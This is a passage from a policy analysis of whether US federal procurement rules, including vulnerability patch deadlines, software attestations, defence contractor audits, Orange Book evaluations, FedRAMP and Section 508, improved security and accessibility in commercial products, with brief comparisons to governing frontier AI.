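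However, this comparison doesn't show whether federal practices spread to companies, because a narrow gap could mean either that companies had copied the federal deadlines or that agencies had largely ignored them.

CISA's figures are more useful because they follow organizations over time. Goldstein and colleagues report that the share of listed vulnerabilities that stayed open for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at civilian agencies. It fell by 31 percent among state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators enrolled in CISA's vulnerability scanning service.

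Since the directive didn't bind the enrolled organizations, some of their improvement could be spillover. But they had volunteered for CISA's help, which suggests they already cared about security, and regular scans would help them find vulnerabilities even without a catalog. CISA gave no figures for organizations outside the service. The larger fall at the agencies suggests that a mandatory deadline achieved more than advice and scanning alone, although the two groups may have started from very different positions.

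Goldstein and colleagues also found a much smaller difference between listed and unlisted vulnerabilities than Edwards did. On average, organizations fixed listed vulnerabilities nine days faster, or 36 days faster if the vulnerabilities faced the internet. Edwards compared medians rather than averages and studied different organizations, so the figures need not agree. Still, estimates ranging from nine to 446 days are a weak basis for any claim about how much the catalog sped up patching.

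#### Slower patching in 2025

More recent data show that organizations are falling behind on patching. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the more than 13,000 organizations in Verizon's annual data breach report completely fixed 26 percent of their catalog vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

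Organizations patched more slowly in 2025, and the main reason seems to be that they had more to patch. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the patching records that the security company Qualys supplied for the Verizon report. Patching had sped up from 2022 to 2024, but in 2025, 35 percent of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27 percent in 2024. However, the total number of cases had risen by 78 percent to 527 million, and organizations closed more cases than in any previous year. Qualys has a commercial interest in this explanation, because Abbasi recommends the kind of automated patching that Qualys promotes.

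The decline therefore doesn't show that organizations stopped paying attention to the catalog, and the catalog may not have caused the earlier improvement either. In 12 percent of the 2025 cases, the listing can't have prompted the patch, because organizations had installed it before CISA listed the vulnerability.

#### The 2026 replacement

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-04. According to ExecutiveGov, it revoked both the 2021 directive and an older one on internet-facing systems. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI might further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

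The catalog remains, but a listing is now only one of four factors that determine the deadline. The others are whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether an attacker could automate the entire attack, and whether a successful attack would give total or partial control. In the most serious cases, an agency has three days to fix the vulnerability and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that other fixed deadlines run up to 60 days. The lowest-risk vulnerabilities can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable.

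CISA also instructed agencies to review their contracts and work out what they need to change to comply. The directive applies directly to a contractor only if that is written into the contract. The 2021 directive already covered systems that companies ran for agencies, but the review gives agencies a chance to write the deadlines into contracts.

Contractors could easily comply only on the systems their federal contracts cover. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out that the directive covers contractors' systems that process federal data, but not every device in their back offices. But if a cloud company runs one service for all its customers, patching it within three days for an agency also patches it for commercial customers. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorizes cloud services for agencies, has announced that its own matching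 rules will become mandatory on 7 December.

The law firm Wiley Rein expects the effects to reach further. Its alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), says that federal cybersecurity expectations often influence broader market practice, but gives no measurements. It also calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule for every organization. Companies that copied the directive would also adopt its lenient parts, such as permission to leave low-risk vulnerabilities until the next upgrade.

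Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, notes that the patching deadlines can start when CISA lists a vulnerability, or earlier, when an agency's own scans find it and report it to a dashboard that CISA can see. CISA required this automated reporting before it attached deadlines to it. Sistany argues that without such a record, requiring organizations to fix whatever they find would encourage them to look less. Software makers don't share an equivalent record with any authority. AI developers would have the same incentive to look less if a rule made them act on dangerous capabilities they discovered but let them decide how much to test.

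### A signed statement from software makers

Patching fixes flaws after software has shipped. Executive Order 14028, President Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021, was supposed to use federal purchasing power to get software makers to ship fewer flaws.

Putting this into practice took almost three years. In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain an attestation from the producers of the software they used. The requirement covered operating systems, applications, cloud software and products containing software, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington. In March 2024, OMB and CISA released a common attestation form. If a producer couldn't sign it, agencies needed an extension from OMB to keep using that producer's software.

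By signing, a company declared that it followed selected practices from the Secure Software Development Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These included protecting the systems it used to build software and checking code for vulnerabilities before release. The company did not have to submit a description of its process or evidence that it followed the practices.

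Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a product. Most software includes code from other developers, and when researchers find a flaw in a popular component, a customer with an SBOM can check which of its software contains that component. M-22-18 let each agency decide whether to require SBOMs, so they never became a general condition of selling to the government. But a company that has compiled an SBOM for an agency should easily be able to send the same file to other customers, such as banks.

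#### Would a signature change how companies write software?

Cybersecurity Dive points out that most software the government buys is the same commercial technology businesses use. So if the attestation led a company to improve its development process, its commercial customers would normally benefit too.

It is much less clear that the attestation led companies to improve anything. SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, defended the requirement as not especially burdensome, saying that any organization with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's standard already. If so, the requirement changed little at those organizations. It could have done more at companies with weak security, but they also had the most reason to hide their shortcomings, and no inspector was checking.

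Signing the attestation did carry some legal risk. Nicholas Leiserson, a former Biden administration official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the attestation made it easier to bring a claim against a vendor that failed to meet its obligations. James Lewis, another former official, argued that vendors' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security "was the real burden". If Lewis is right, some companies probably checked their practices before signing, while others may have hired a lawyer to make sure the wording was safe.

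#### The 2026 rescission

OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Its director, Russell Vought, wrote that the earlier policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also said the policy had failed to account for insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurances it needs. It can still use the common form and can write contracts that require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request.

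The government had estimated that the form would take three hours and 20 minutes to complete, according to CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*. Critics said the form was only part of the work. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that vendors with many products and versions still faced substantial paperwork. Some agencies asked additional questions, and some asked vendors to vouch for products they had long since stopped supporting.

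Defenders of the form replied that it spared vendors from completing many different ones. Allan Friedman, who had led CISA's work on software transparency, said it was meant to save them from "dozens of unique requirements". SAFECode noted that one attestation had covered the whole government, and expected vendors to spend time on custom paperwork if each agency now wrote its own rules. Even Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that welcomed the rescission, urged the White House to prevent fragmented requirements.

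The defenders have the stronger case on paperwork, since the problems Schwartz described came largely from agencies departing from a common process. OMB's complaint that the policy was unproven is harder to dismiss. In the press coverage, defenders argued that the requirement gave vendors better incentives, but they cited no figures on how many vendors had changed their practices, let alone how many had done so for commercial products. OMB's replacement is also unproven, because no one has shown that requirements tailored to each agency work better.

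Researchers could use the rescission to test the policy's effect. If some vendors followed secure practices only because of the attestation, they should now start to cut back, and fewer vendors would offer SBOMs to commercial customers or scan their code before release. Vendors that had adopted the practices for their own reasons would continue them.

European law will make the results harder to interpret. As Sistany describes, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and further duties, including patching, begin in December 2027. A vendor that sells in both markets may keep up secure practices because of the European law. The common form was also in general use for less than two years, a short time to change how a large company develops software.

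### Inspections of defence contractors

The Defense Department learned that suppliers' unchecked promises were unreliable several years before OMB adopted its form. Its early cybersecurity rules only required suppliers to declare that they were secure, Schoemaker writes. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they weren't meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic.

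The audit showed that a company could promise to follow the rules and still lack basic protections, but nine contractors are too few to show how common the problem was across an industry with more than 200,000 suppliers. Three years later, OMB nonetheless chose self-attestation for commercial software.

After the audit, the department introduced three levels of assessment. At the lowest level, suppliers still assessed themselves. At the middle level, officials interviewed the supplier and reviewed its security plan. At the highest, they visited the supplier to confirm that it had put the plan into effect.

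The department also proposed a more demanding scheme, CMMC, that would have required most suppliers to pass an on-site assessment before they could win a contract. Suppliers and government agencies objected to the bureaucracy, and some worried about relying on private auditors. The department went back to its three levels while it revised the plan. The revision cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085 and focused on those whose systems would hold sensitive information.

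#### What checking costs

The department's draft rule estimated that an outside assessment and certification would cost each company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. It put the total annual cost at $4 billion outside the department and $10 million within it. Schoemaker notes that neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves. For a large aircraft manufacturer, $37,000 is negligible, but a small machine shop that makes a few parts for the same aircraft might give up defence work.

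The department began writing the revised scheme into contracts in November 2025, six years after the audit. It planned to start mainly with self-assessments and begin phasing in outside certification a year later. The delay weakens the case for expecting procurement to move faster than legislation, especially since the department was enforcing security controls already in its contracts.

Cost would be a smaller obstacle to inspecting frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and companies of their size could afford an assessment that cost a hundred times as much as CMMC's. Finding qualified assessors could be harder. A CMMC assessor can check whether a company requires a second step at login, but few people outside the developers know how to judge a test for loss of control. Schoemaker recommends auditing only higher-risk AI systems and using private auditors, with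 the government making the final decision.

#### How far did the defence rules reach?

A contractor that keeps everything on one network has to secure the whole network to protect the defence information on it, so its commercial work gets the same protection. But because the revised scheme depends on what information a system holds, a contractor could instead move the sensitive files to a separate network and leave the rest of the business unchanged. Larger companies have more reason to do this because they have more commercial work to keep out of the assessment.

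Schoemaker's evidence of wider influence concerns NIST's cybersecurity framework instead. The framework has become a "de facto standard" for governments and industries around the world, which Schoemaker attributes to the US government being a major customer. That may explain why American suppliers adopted it, but not why foreign governments did, since they weren't competing for US contracts. NIST publishes the framework for free, which probably explains at least some of its popularity.

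### Did free information do better than signed promises?

The KEV catalog has spread furthest, in that organizations with no federal business can use it and security companies have built it into the tools they sell. There is no comparable evidence that the attestation or CMMC is used outside federal work. It is still uncertain whether the catalog made private organizations patch faster.

Comparing the attestation with the list of vulnerabilities isn't entirely fair, because the incentives differ. An organization that patches a listed vulnerability protects itself, usually with a patch someone else wrote. A software maker that improves its development process spends its own money, and much of the benefit goes to its customers. A free guide to secure development would have had the same difficulty. NIST's development framework was available to every software maker before OMB asked for signed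 attestations, and OMB turned to purchasing power because it thought publication alone was not enough.

Agencies, which were under an order, also seem to have met more of the deadlines than other organizations with the same catalog, even though they faced no penalties for missing them. CISA could at least see which agencies were late, whereas agencies had no routine way to check whether the software attestations they collected were true.

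The closest AI equivalent to CISA's catalog would be a public list of the jailbreaks that attackers already use, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers would have a commercial reason to consult it, and smaller companies without their own red teams might gain the most. But CISA lists a vulnerability only when a remedy exists, and developers don't have a reliable remedy for every jailbreak, so a public list could help attackers more than defenders.

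Evaluation and red-teaming are more like secure software development than like patching, because developers do them internally, where outsiders can't easily observe them. The 2019 audit is a more relevant precedent for these practices than the catalog. It suggests that an agency should not accept a developer's signed statement without some way to check it.

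## Did federal security certification raise the security of commercial products?

The Defense Department had evaluators examine commercial operating systems long before OMB asked software makers for signed statements. Since 2011, FedRAMP has similarly had independent companies test cloud services. Either program could also have made products more secure for private customers, if suppliers sold those customers the same version that the assessors examined.

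### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s, many people could use one computer at the same time, and the armed forces wanted to keep classified files on machines that people without clearance also used. The government first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s, the Defense Department decided instead to write security criteria, have computer makers build commercial products to meet them, and have government evaluators check the results. Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before publication and later led Microsoft's secure development programme, recounts this change in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

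The Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. A centre at the National Security Agency assigned each product it evaluated to a security class.

| Class | What the class added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control of access, and a record of what users do | 32 |
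| B1 | Security labels and mandatory control | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | A more rigorous design around the same controls | 11 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory control, the system labels each file with a classification and stops programs and users, including the owner, from passing secret content to anyone without clearance.

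The department expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the more secure systems it wanted. It also assumed that businesses would want mandatory controls, creating a large market for them.

Evaluations soon led to disputes. The centre's deputy director had named IBM's security product RACF in a speech as a likely candidate for C2, but in 1984 the evaluators put it in the lower class C1, apparently because it didn't guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, although a competing product had it. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the criteria for the lower classes barely mentioned, so vendors hired people to write documents that their developers didn't use. Evaluators and vendors posted more than 2,500 entries over 15 years in an online forum about the criteria.

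The centre completed only 20 evaluations by the end of 1990. The figures are for evaluations rather than vendors, and some products went through evaluation several times as new versions came out. Lipner gives no typical length for an evaluation.

#### Which features reached ordinary customers?

Few customers wanted the most secure systems. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers but stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy. Mandatory controls were also awkward to use. When the Naval Research Laboratory tested them in a military email system, the system was almost unusable.

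The government did better with a more modest demand. In 1987 it required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations rose to a peak of 17 in 1994. Because most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, nearly every commercial operating system that agencies could buy had been through a C2 evaluation.

The difference fits the cost model described earlier. A vendor could put C2 features into the product it sold to everyone, so extending them to commercial customers cost little (low *q*). Mandatory controls would have inconvenienced those customers (high *q*), and government sales alone (*G*) were too small to pay for a separate product. C2 looks like a case of company-wide adoption, whereas too few buyers, even within government, wanted products in the higher classes.

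But vendors might have added the C2 features anyway, because any business with a shared computer has reason to control who opens a file and to record what users do. Lipner treats this as an open question, and the figures include no comparison group that could settle it.

It is also doubtful that evaluation made products harder to attack. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to demonstrate flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than others. A likely explanation is that evaluators concentrated on security features and design documents, while many attacks exploit mistakes elsewhere in the code.

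#### The Common Criteria

An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book largely because of trade. The American centre evaluated only US vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. A company selling on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations. Governments signed the Common Criteria in 1999, and it also replaced the Orange Book's European counterpart. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

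This reduced duplication but did not resolve the doubts about effectiveness. The member countries eventually concluded that examining products and their design documents in detail brought no benefit, and switched to narrower tests of specified features. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, didn't improve security enough to justify their cost.

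Lipner credits the Orange Book with making vendors more aware of security and with starting government evaluation of commercial products, but thinks it probably did more harm than good. In Lipner's view, the government was too small a customer to fundamentally change how vendors built products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes it asked for. Frontier developers might likewise add a feature that every customer can use, but government sales would have to be much larger to support a requirement that makes a model less useful to commercial customers.

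### How FedRAMP works

An agency that uses a cloud service stores its information on computers that another organization runs, so it can't secure them all itself. OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 to give agencies a common way of checking the security of these services. The General Services Administration manages the programme, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes FedRAMP's traditional process in *Cloud Security* (2024) and *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). FedRAMP is replacing this process, known as Rev5, but still accepts applications under it.

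1. **Control baseline.** The provider works out whether a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. The answer places the service at the low, moderate or high level. Each level has a baseline, a minimum set of security controls based on NIST standards.
2. **Independent assessment.** The provider writes a security plan and hires an outside assessor to test the controls. The assessor reports any weaknesses, and the provider draws up a schedule for fixing them.
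3. **Authorization.** An agency that wants the service reviews the documents, decides whether it can accept the remaining risk, and signs an authorization to operate. The FedRAMP office then reviews the file and lists the service as authorized. Providers could also apply to a joint board of officials from three departments, which the 2022 law replaced.
4. **Continuous monitoring.** The provider sends monthly updates on its security and has the core controls retested at least once a year. It must also follow federal rules on reporting incidents.
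5. **Reuse.** Other agencies can rely on the same file when they issue their own authorizations, which saves them from repeating the assessment.

The 2022 law strengthened the last step. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), OMB's memorandum M-24-15, explains that agencies must presume an existing assessment is adequate for use at the same level or below, unless they demonstrate a need for more security or find the file seriously deficient.

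The provider chooses and pays its own assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient. But two of the providers GAO questioned in 2023 complained that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one said a strict reading could raise its costs significantly.

### What did agencies and providers report?

For its 2019 report, GAO surveyed 24 large agencies and 83 cloud providers, and 47 of the providers replied. Eleven agencies said FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten said security had stayed the same, and two didn't answer. One said its data was less secure because it had lost control and insight by moving to the cloud.

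These are officials' opinions about federal data, and they don't isolate the effect of certification. The ten agencies that reported no change were comparing security before and after their data moved to an authorized cloud. An agency that moved from an old server room to a large, well-staffed cloud provider might have become more secure even without FedRAMP's checks.

Of 23 agencies, 22 found the independent assessments at least slightly beneficial, but 21 said continuous monitoring after authorization needed improvement. Providers often supplied their security information as copy-protected PDFs and other static documents, which agencies couldn't feed into their own monitoring software. Staff had to open the files one by one to check whether a control was still working.

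Providers complained most about the resources needed for authorization, which 36 of the 47 that replied called a major or moderate challenge. GAO warned that its results don't represent all agencies or providers.

#### Growth and gaps in use

The 24 agencies' use of FedRAMP grew from 390 authorizations in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023, according to GAO. By then, 300 authorized services were on the market, with an average of about five authorizations each, which suggests that agencies often reused one another's work.

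However, agencies kept using services that FedRAMP had never authorized. In 2019, 15 of the 24 reported that they didn't always use the programme, and one was using 90 unauthorized services. In early fiscal 2023, nine agencies still reported using some, including the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. Officials at two agencies said that some services met special needs or predated the programme, but GAO also blamed OMB for not monitoring compliance adequately.

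Providers can sometimes win federal customers without authorization, which weakens their incentive to seek it. Lack of enforcement seems to have similarly weakened Italy's open-source law.

Agencies that try to follow the rule can have a limited choice of services. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), officials at 15 of 24 agencies reported difficulty obtaining authorized cloud services.

#### What authorization costs

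GAO obtained cost estimates from eight providers, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The figures aren't directly comparable. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, whereas a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Most agency estimates of the cost of sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000, but one was $12,000 and another was $706,000.

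As with CMMC, a frontier developer could easily afford these sums, but a small company might give up federal business.

### Do commercial customers get the same security?

Young's memorandum contains the clearest official statement of the spillover claim. In it, Young told FedRAMP not to require or encourage separate cloud services for the government. Young argued that providers have an incentive to build the security improvements they make for FedRAMP into their core services, "benefiting all customers". In another passage, Young described a narrower aim: improvements that protect all of a provider's federal customers. Young gave no measurements to support either version.

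The 2024 GAO report has some relevant evidence, but from only 11 providers. Eight said that changing their services to meet FedRAMP's requirements was expensive and slow. Several had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer the infrastructure, and two had to change how they encrypted data. If they made these changes to a shared service, their commercial customers received them too, but GAO doesn't say how many providers changed a shared service.

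Four of the providers, however, said that to comply with FedRAMP they had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in a separate federal environment, even though their commercial environments already had them. Those companies' private customers would have gained nothing from the extra work.

It is hard to say how typical they are. JD Supra's *FedRAMP Rewritten*, a legal analysis of Young's memorandum, described separate government services as common practice but gave no count. GAO also does not count how many authorized services are the same ones commercial customers use.

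Agencies may prefer separation. A law firm's post on LexBlog suggested that some probably consider government-only clouds more secure. A separate cloud keeps federal data away from other customers, any of whom might be an attacker or have a stolen account. Young argued instead that agencies benefit from using the same version as other customers, because providers spend most of their money on it and release improvements to it first. Both views could be right, since they involve different risks.

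FedRAMP has kept Young's policy. *Agency Use* (2026), a public preview of its new rules, says that agencies should encourage the use of commercial cloud services without creating incentives for government-specific ones. But the policy may influence new providers more than established ones. A provider that has already built a separate government environment has paid much of the cost of splitting its products, so it would save less by merging them now than it would have saved by never separating them.

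Separate versions also limit FedRAMP's value as a credential. A LEED plaque refers to the building it hangs in, but a FedRAMP authorization may cover only the provider's government cloud. In that case, a state agency or hospital that buys the commercial version learns little from the authorization about the security of what it's buying.

#### How could someone test the claim?

Neither GAO's survey results nor Young's memorandum measures security for commercial customers. Outside scans like those in Edwards's patching study could show whether providers fixed flaws in their commercial services faster after authorization.

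The most useful comparison would be between authorized providers that run one environment and those that run two. If FedRAMP improves commercial security by changing shared systems, commercial security should improve mainly among providers with one environment. If it improved equally in both groups, the cause might be something else, such as a general rise in security spending among companies preparing to sell to large customers.

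In 2026 FedRAMP stopped publishing how often agencies reuse each authorization. Those figures showed outsiders which services agencies relied on most, though they wouldn't have shown any effect on private buyers.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP's new process, 20x, is meant to be faster and rely less on paperwork. It began as a pilot, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced its general release on 25 June 2026. Providers are to show their security with measurable evidence that agencies can reuse. OMB had already told FedRAMP to collect security information in a form that software can read, which would address the complaint about copy-protected documents.

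The 2026 rules sort services into classes from A to D. FedRAMP opened Classes A to C to applicants in August and was still preparing a pilot for Class D. FedRAMP says it will stop accepting new applications under the old process on 11 June 2027, but existing certifications under that process will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

*Time for a Change*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that under the new rules, providers largely define and justify their own security methods instead of following detailed instructions. This should make it easier for a company to certify the service it already sells. In the cost model, this reduces *q* because a provider has fewer changes to impose on its other customers.

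It could also mean that certification spreads fewer security improvements to commercial products. A provider that can justify its existing methods may obtain certification without improving its security, as some companies probably could with the software attestation. The number of certified commercial services could therefore rise sharply while their security stayed the same.

The government has also made it easier to start the authorization process. Four providers told GAO they had struggled to find an agency willing to sponsor them. Young's memorandum allows the FedRAMP director to authorize a service without a sponsor if several agencies are likely to use it.

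### What does FedRAMP certify about an AI service?

FedRAMP gave some AI products priority during the 20x pilot. Its selection criteria included features that large organizations need and a guarantee that the provider would separate and protect customers' data. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, was first on the list.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API platform, which lets other software send requests to OpenAI's models. The 20x process was still in its pilot stage when OpenAI received the authorization. In November, the AI search company Perplexity became the first company to obtain Class C certification through the full process, as Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. Class C is the nearest equivalent to the old moderate level.

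OpenAI offers its FedRAMP-authorized products as separate versions from its commercial ones, although federal policy encourages shared commercial services. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the authorized versions lack some commercial features, and API customers must send their requests through a designated government route. The authorized and commercial versions may still share much of their infrastructure, in which case some security work would benefit both.

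#### Secure hosting and safe behaviour

A FedRAMP authorization means that an assessor has examined how a service protects federal information, and that agencies can presume the protection is adequate. Young specified that an authorization isn't an endorsement of the product. For an AI service, the relevant controls govern, for example, who can log in, how the provider encrypts data, and how quickly it fixes software flaws.

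The authorization covers only whether the service protects conversations from outsiders, not how the model behaves. A chatbot could meet every requirement for encryption and access and still invent legal cases or help a user plan a biological attack.

FedRAMP assessments can include red-teaming, but the red team tries to break through the cloud service's defences, not to make the model misbehave. The two kinds of red-teaming overlap when an attacker uses a prompt to make a model disclose another customer's files, because the weakness in the model's behaviour is also a weakness in data protection.

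Under the preview of the 2026 FedRAMP rules, agencies can't add security requirements to a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate approves. This helps providers by preventing each agency from writing its own rules, but it also makes the FedRAMP standard partly a maximum as well as a minimum. An agency could still argue that the restriction doesn't cover a test of a model's advice on weapons, because the test concerns safety rather than cloud security.

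Secure hosting matters for one frontier risk, the theft of model weights. But FedRAMP covers cloud services that handle federal information, so it wouldn't normally apply to a training cluster that holds none. A developer may keep copies of the same weights in its research systems, commercial service and government service, and a thief needs only one. Strong controls on the government copy would do little to prevent theft unless the developer protected the other copies equally well.

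## Did federal accessibility rules make commercial technology more accessible?

Technology is accessible if people with disabilities can use it, for example if a blind person's software can read the screen aloud. Accessibility rules seem more likely than cloud security rules to affect commercial products. A cloud provider can run a separate service for the government, but a software company has little reason to make a separate accessible version just for agencies.

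Tillipman presents the main federal accessibility rule, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as a template for how Congress could use purchasing to govern frontier AI. Tillipman says, without giving data, that vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into a product than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines, so the rule reshaped the commercial market without regulating it.

### What Section 508 requires

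Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986, but that version called only for guidelines on electronic equipment. Most agencies ignored them. Congress strengthened the wording in 1992, with little more success. *Making Federal Information Technology Accessible* (Yukins, 2004), a case study of the law, attributes this to the lack of any real means of enforcement.

The 1998 rewrite was much stricter. *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended*, published by the General Services Administration (GSA), covers technology that agencies develop, buy, maintain or use. An agency must make sure that disabled people, both on its staff and among the public, can get and use its information roughly as well as everyone else can. The law required the US Access Board, a federal body that writes accessibility standards, to define this duty in technical terms, and it gave disabled people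 the right to file a complaint against an agency or sue it. The Access Board published its standards in December 2000, and they became enforceable in June 2001.

The duty falls on agencies, not vendors, and it has several exceptions:

- **Undue burden.** An agency can buy an inaccessible product if an accessible one would involve significant difficulty or expense, given the agency's resources. It must then provide the information in some other way.
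- **Commercial non-availability.** If no product on the market meets all the standards, the agency must buy the one that best meets them.
- **National security.** The law exempts weapons and intelligence systems, but not ordinary systems such as a military payroll.
- **Contractors' own equipment.** A contractor doesn't have to make the technology in its own offices accessible unless it will supply that technology to the government.

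Congress never settled whether the law was meant to change the private market. Senator Christopher Dodd, one of its main supporters, hoped it would encourage private companies to adopt similar practices, and many disability advocates saw that as the real goal. Others in Congress wanted only to make federal technology accessible. Yukins thinks support for the law would probably have collapsed if Congress had openly debated the cost of the broader aim.

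An economic assessment for the Access Board estimated that the standards would cost society between $177 million and $1.07 billion a year, while the government would gain at most $466 million in productivity. The assessment did not show that the benefits exceeded the costs, so it also cited civil rights as a justification. The Access Board cited spillover to people outside the government as a further benefit.

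#### Separate standards for websites

The Access Board may have limited this spillover by writing its own rules for websites. Its advisory committee had recommended the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards group, had developed with industry and disability organizations. The board replied that the consortium hadn't written WCAG for regulatory enforcement.

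The consortium warned that a separate federal standard would fragment the industry's efforts. The makers of Bobby, a popular program for checking websites, had to offer separate tests for Section 508 and WCAG, and a site that passed the federal test could fail the other. Some states followed WCAG and others the federal rules. Yukins argues that web developers' skills would have transferred more easily to commercial work if the government had used WCAG.

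The Access Board largely ended this split in 2017 by adopting WCAG 2.0 at Level AA, the middle of the guidelines' three levels. Simcoe and Toffel's green building study suggests that this should have helped, because the cities they studied also specified a standard that private builders could already use.

### How vendors came to describe their own products

Treasury Department officials objected that government buyers lacked the expertise to check whether a product met the standards, which contained about eight pages of technical requirements. Some officials wanted vendors or outside testers to certify products instead. Industry groups strongly opposed both ideas. The Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, argued that outside testing would slow product development and raise intellectual property problems.

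As a compromise, the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, worked with GSA in 2001 to create a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). According to *Federal Regulation Creates Economic Incentives For Competition, Innovation Among Technology Companies* (Ruby, 2003), Microsoft chaired the industry working group that led the effort. Ruby managed regulatory affairs for Microsoft's accessibility group.

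A VPAT lists the standards one by one, and the vendor states how far the product complies with each and adds any remarks. One standard, for example, requires that people can operate the software from a keyboard. Vendors often post the completed form online, where customers and competitors can read it. This makes it more informative than the software security attestation.

But the VPAT also protected vendors. Its early instructions included a reminder to vendors that a product that appeared to fail a standard might still comply as an innovative alternative. Yukins observes that vendors who added careful caveats had little legal exposure, and that industry could cite the VPAT to argue against a tougher contract clause. The Information Technology Association of America had asked for a standard clause in 2001, when agencies were writing their own. A year later it said no clause was needed, partly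 because the VPAT was working well. The government still had no standard clause when Yukins wrote in 2004.

#### Who else asks for a VPAT?

In 2003, Ruby described states and universities copying the federal purchasing policy. Microassist, a company that sells accessibility services, reported in 2018 that almost all federal solicitations required a VPAT, and that state and local governments, non-profits and some private companies had adopted the form. Tillipman also writes that other public buyers and large companies came to demand the documentation.

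There are good reasons to believe that use of the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT) spread beyond federal agencies, although none of these sources counts how many buyers ask for it. A vendor that has completed a VPAT for an agency can send it to a university with almost no extra work, and the university doesn't have to write its own questionnaire. The 2017 version also covers the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) and the European accessibility standard for public purchasing, so a vendor can use one document in both the US and Europe.

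Complaints about the accuracy of these documents are common. Microassist, which earns money by helping companies with VPATs, says some vendors misunderstand the standards or rush to finish the form before a bid is due, while others answer vaguely. The 2017 version asks how the vendor evaluated the product but lists "general product knowledge" as a suggested answer. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, agencies also described vendors' accessibility reports as inconsistent or unreliable. Neither source gives an error rate.

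### Did suppliers make their products more accessible?

Microsoft's account supports Tillipman's explanation. Ruby wrote that the company tested every new product against the federal standards and built only one version for government, business and home users, so any feature it added for agencies would reach all its customers. In the cost model described earlier, a separate government version (*D*) would have cost more than giving everyone the same features (*q*).

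This would be company-wide adoption, but the evidence comes from Microsoft itself. Ruby was arguing that Section 508 was a good law that had encouraged competition, and didn't identify any feature Microsoft had added because of it. Microsoft also said it had long been committed to accessibility, so it might have added some of the features without the law.

Ruby also quotes a 2003 speech by Erkki Liikanen, then a member of the European Commission. Liikanen said a European mobile phone maker had told a workshop that Section 508 was the main reason it considered accessibility in its products. This is stronger evidence because the company itself named the cause and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of an American law, but it is still a second-hand report of one unnamed company's remark.

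#### Weak pressure to meet every standard

The exception for commercial non-availability gives suppliers less reason to meet the standards fully. If no accounting program fully meets them, an agency can still buy one, so a supplier's program needs only to be more accessible than competing programs. Competition could still improve accessibility, but the original standards gave agencies no method for ranking products that failed in different ways.

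A company that loses a federal contract can protest that the winner's product is inaccessible, but Yukins knew of only one published decision on such a protest by 2004. Anecdotal evidence suggested that vendors feared a protest would draw scrutiny to their own products, since almost nothing on the market was fully accessible.

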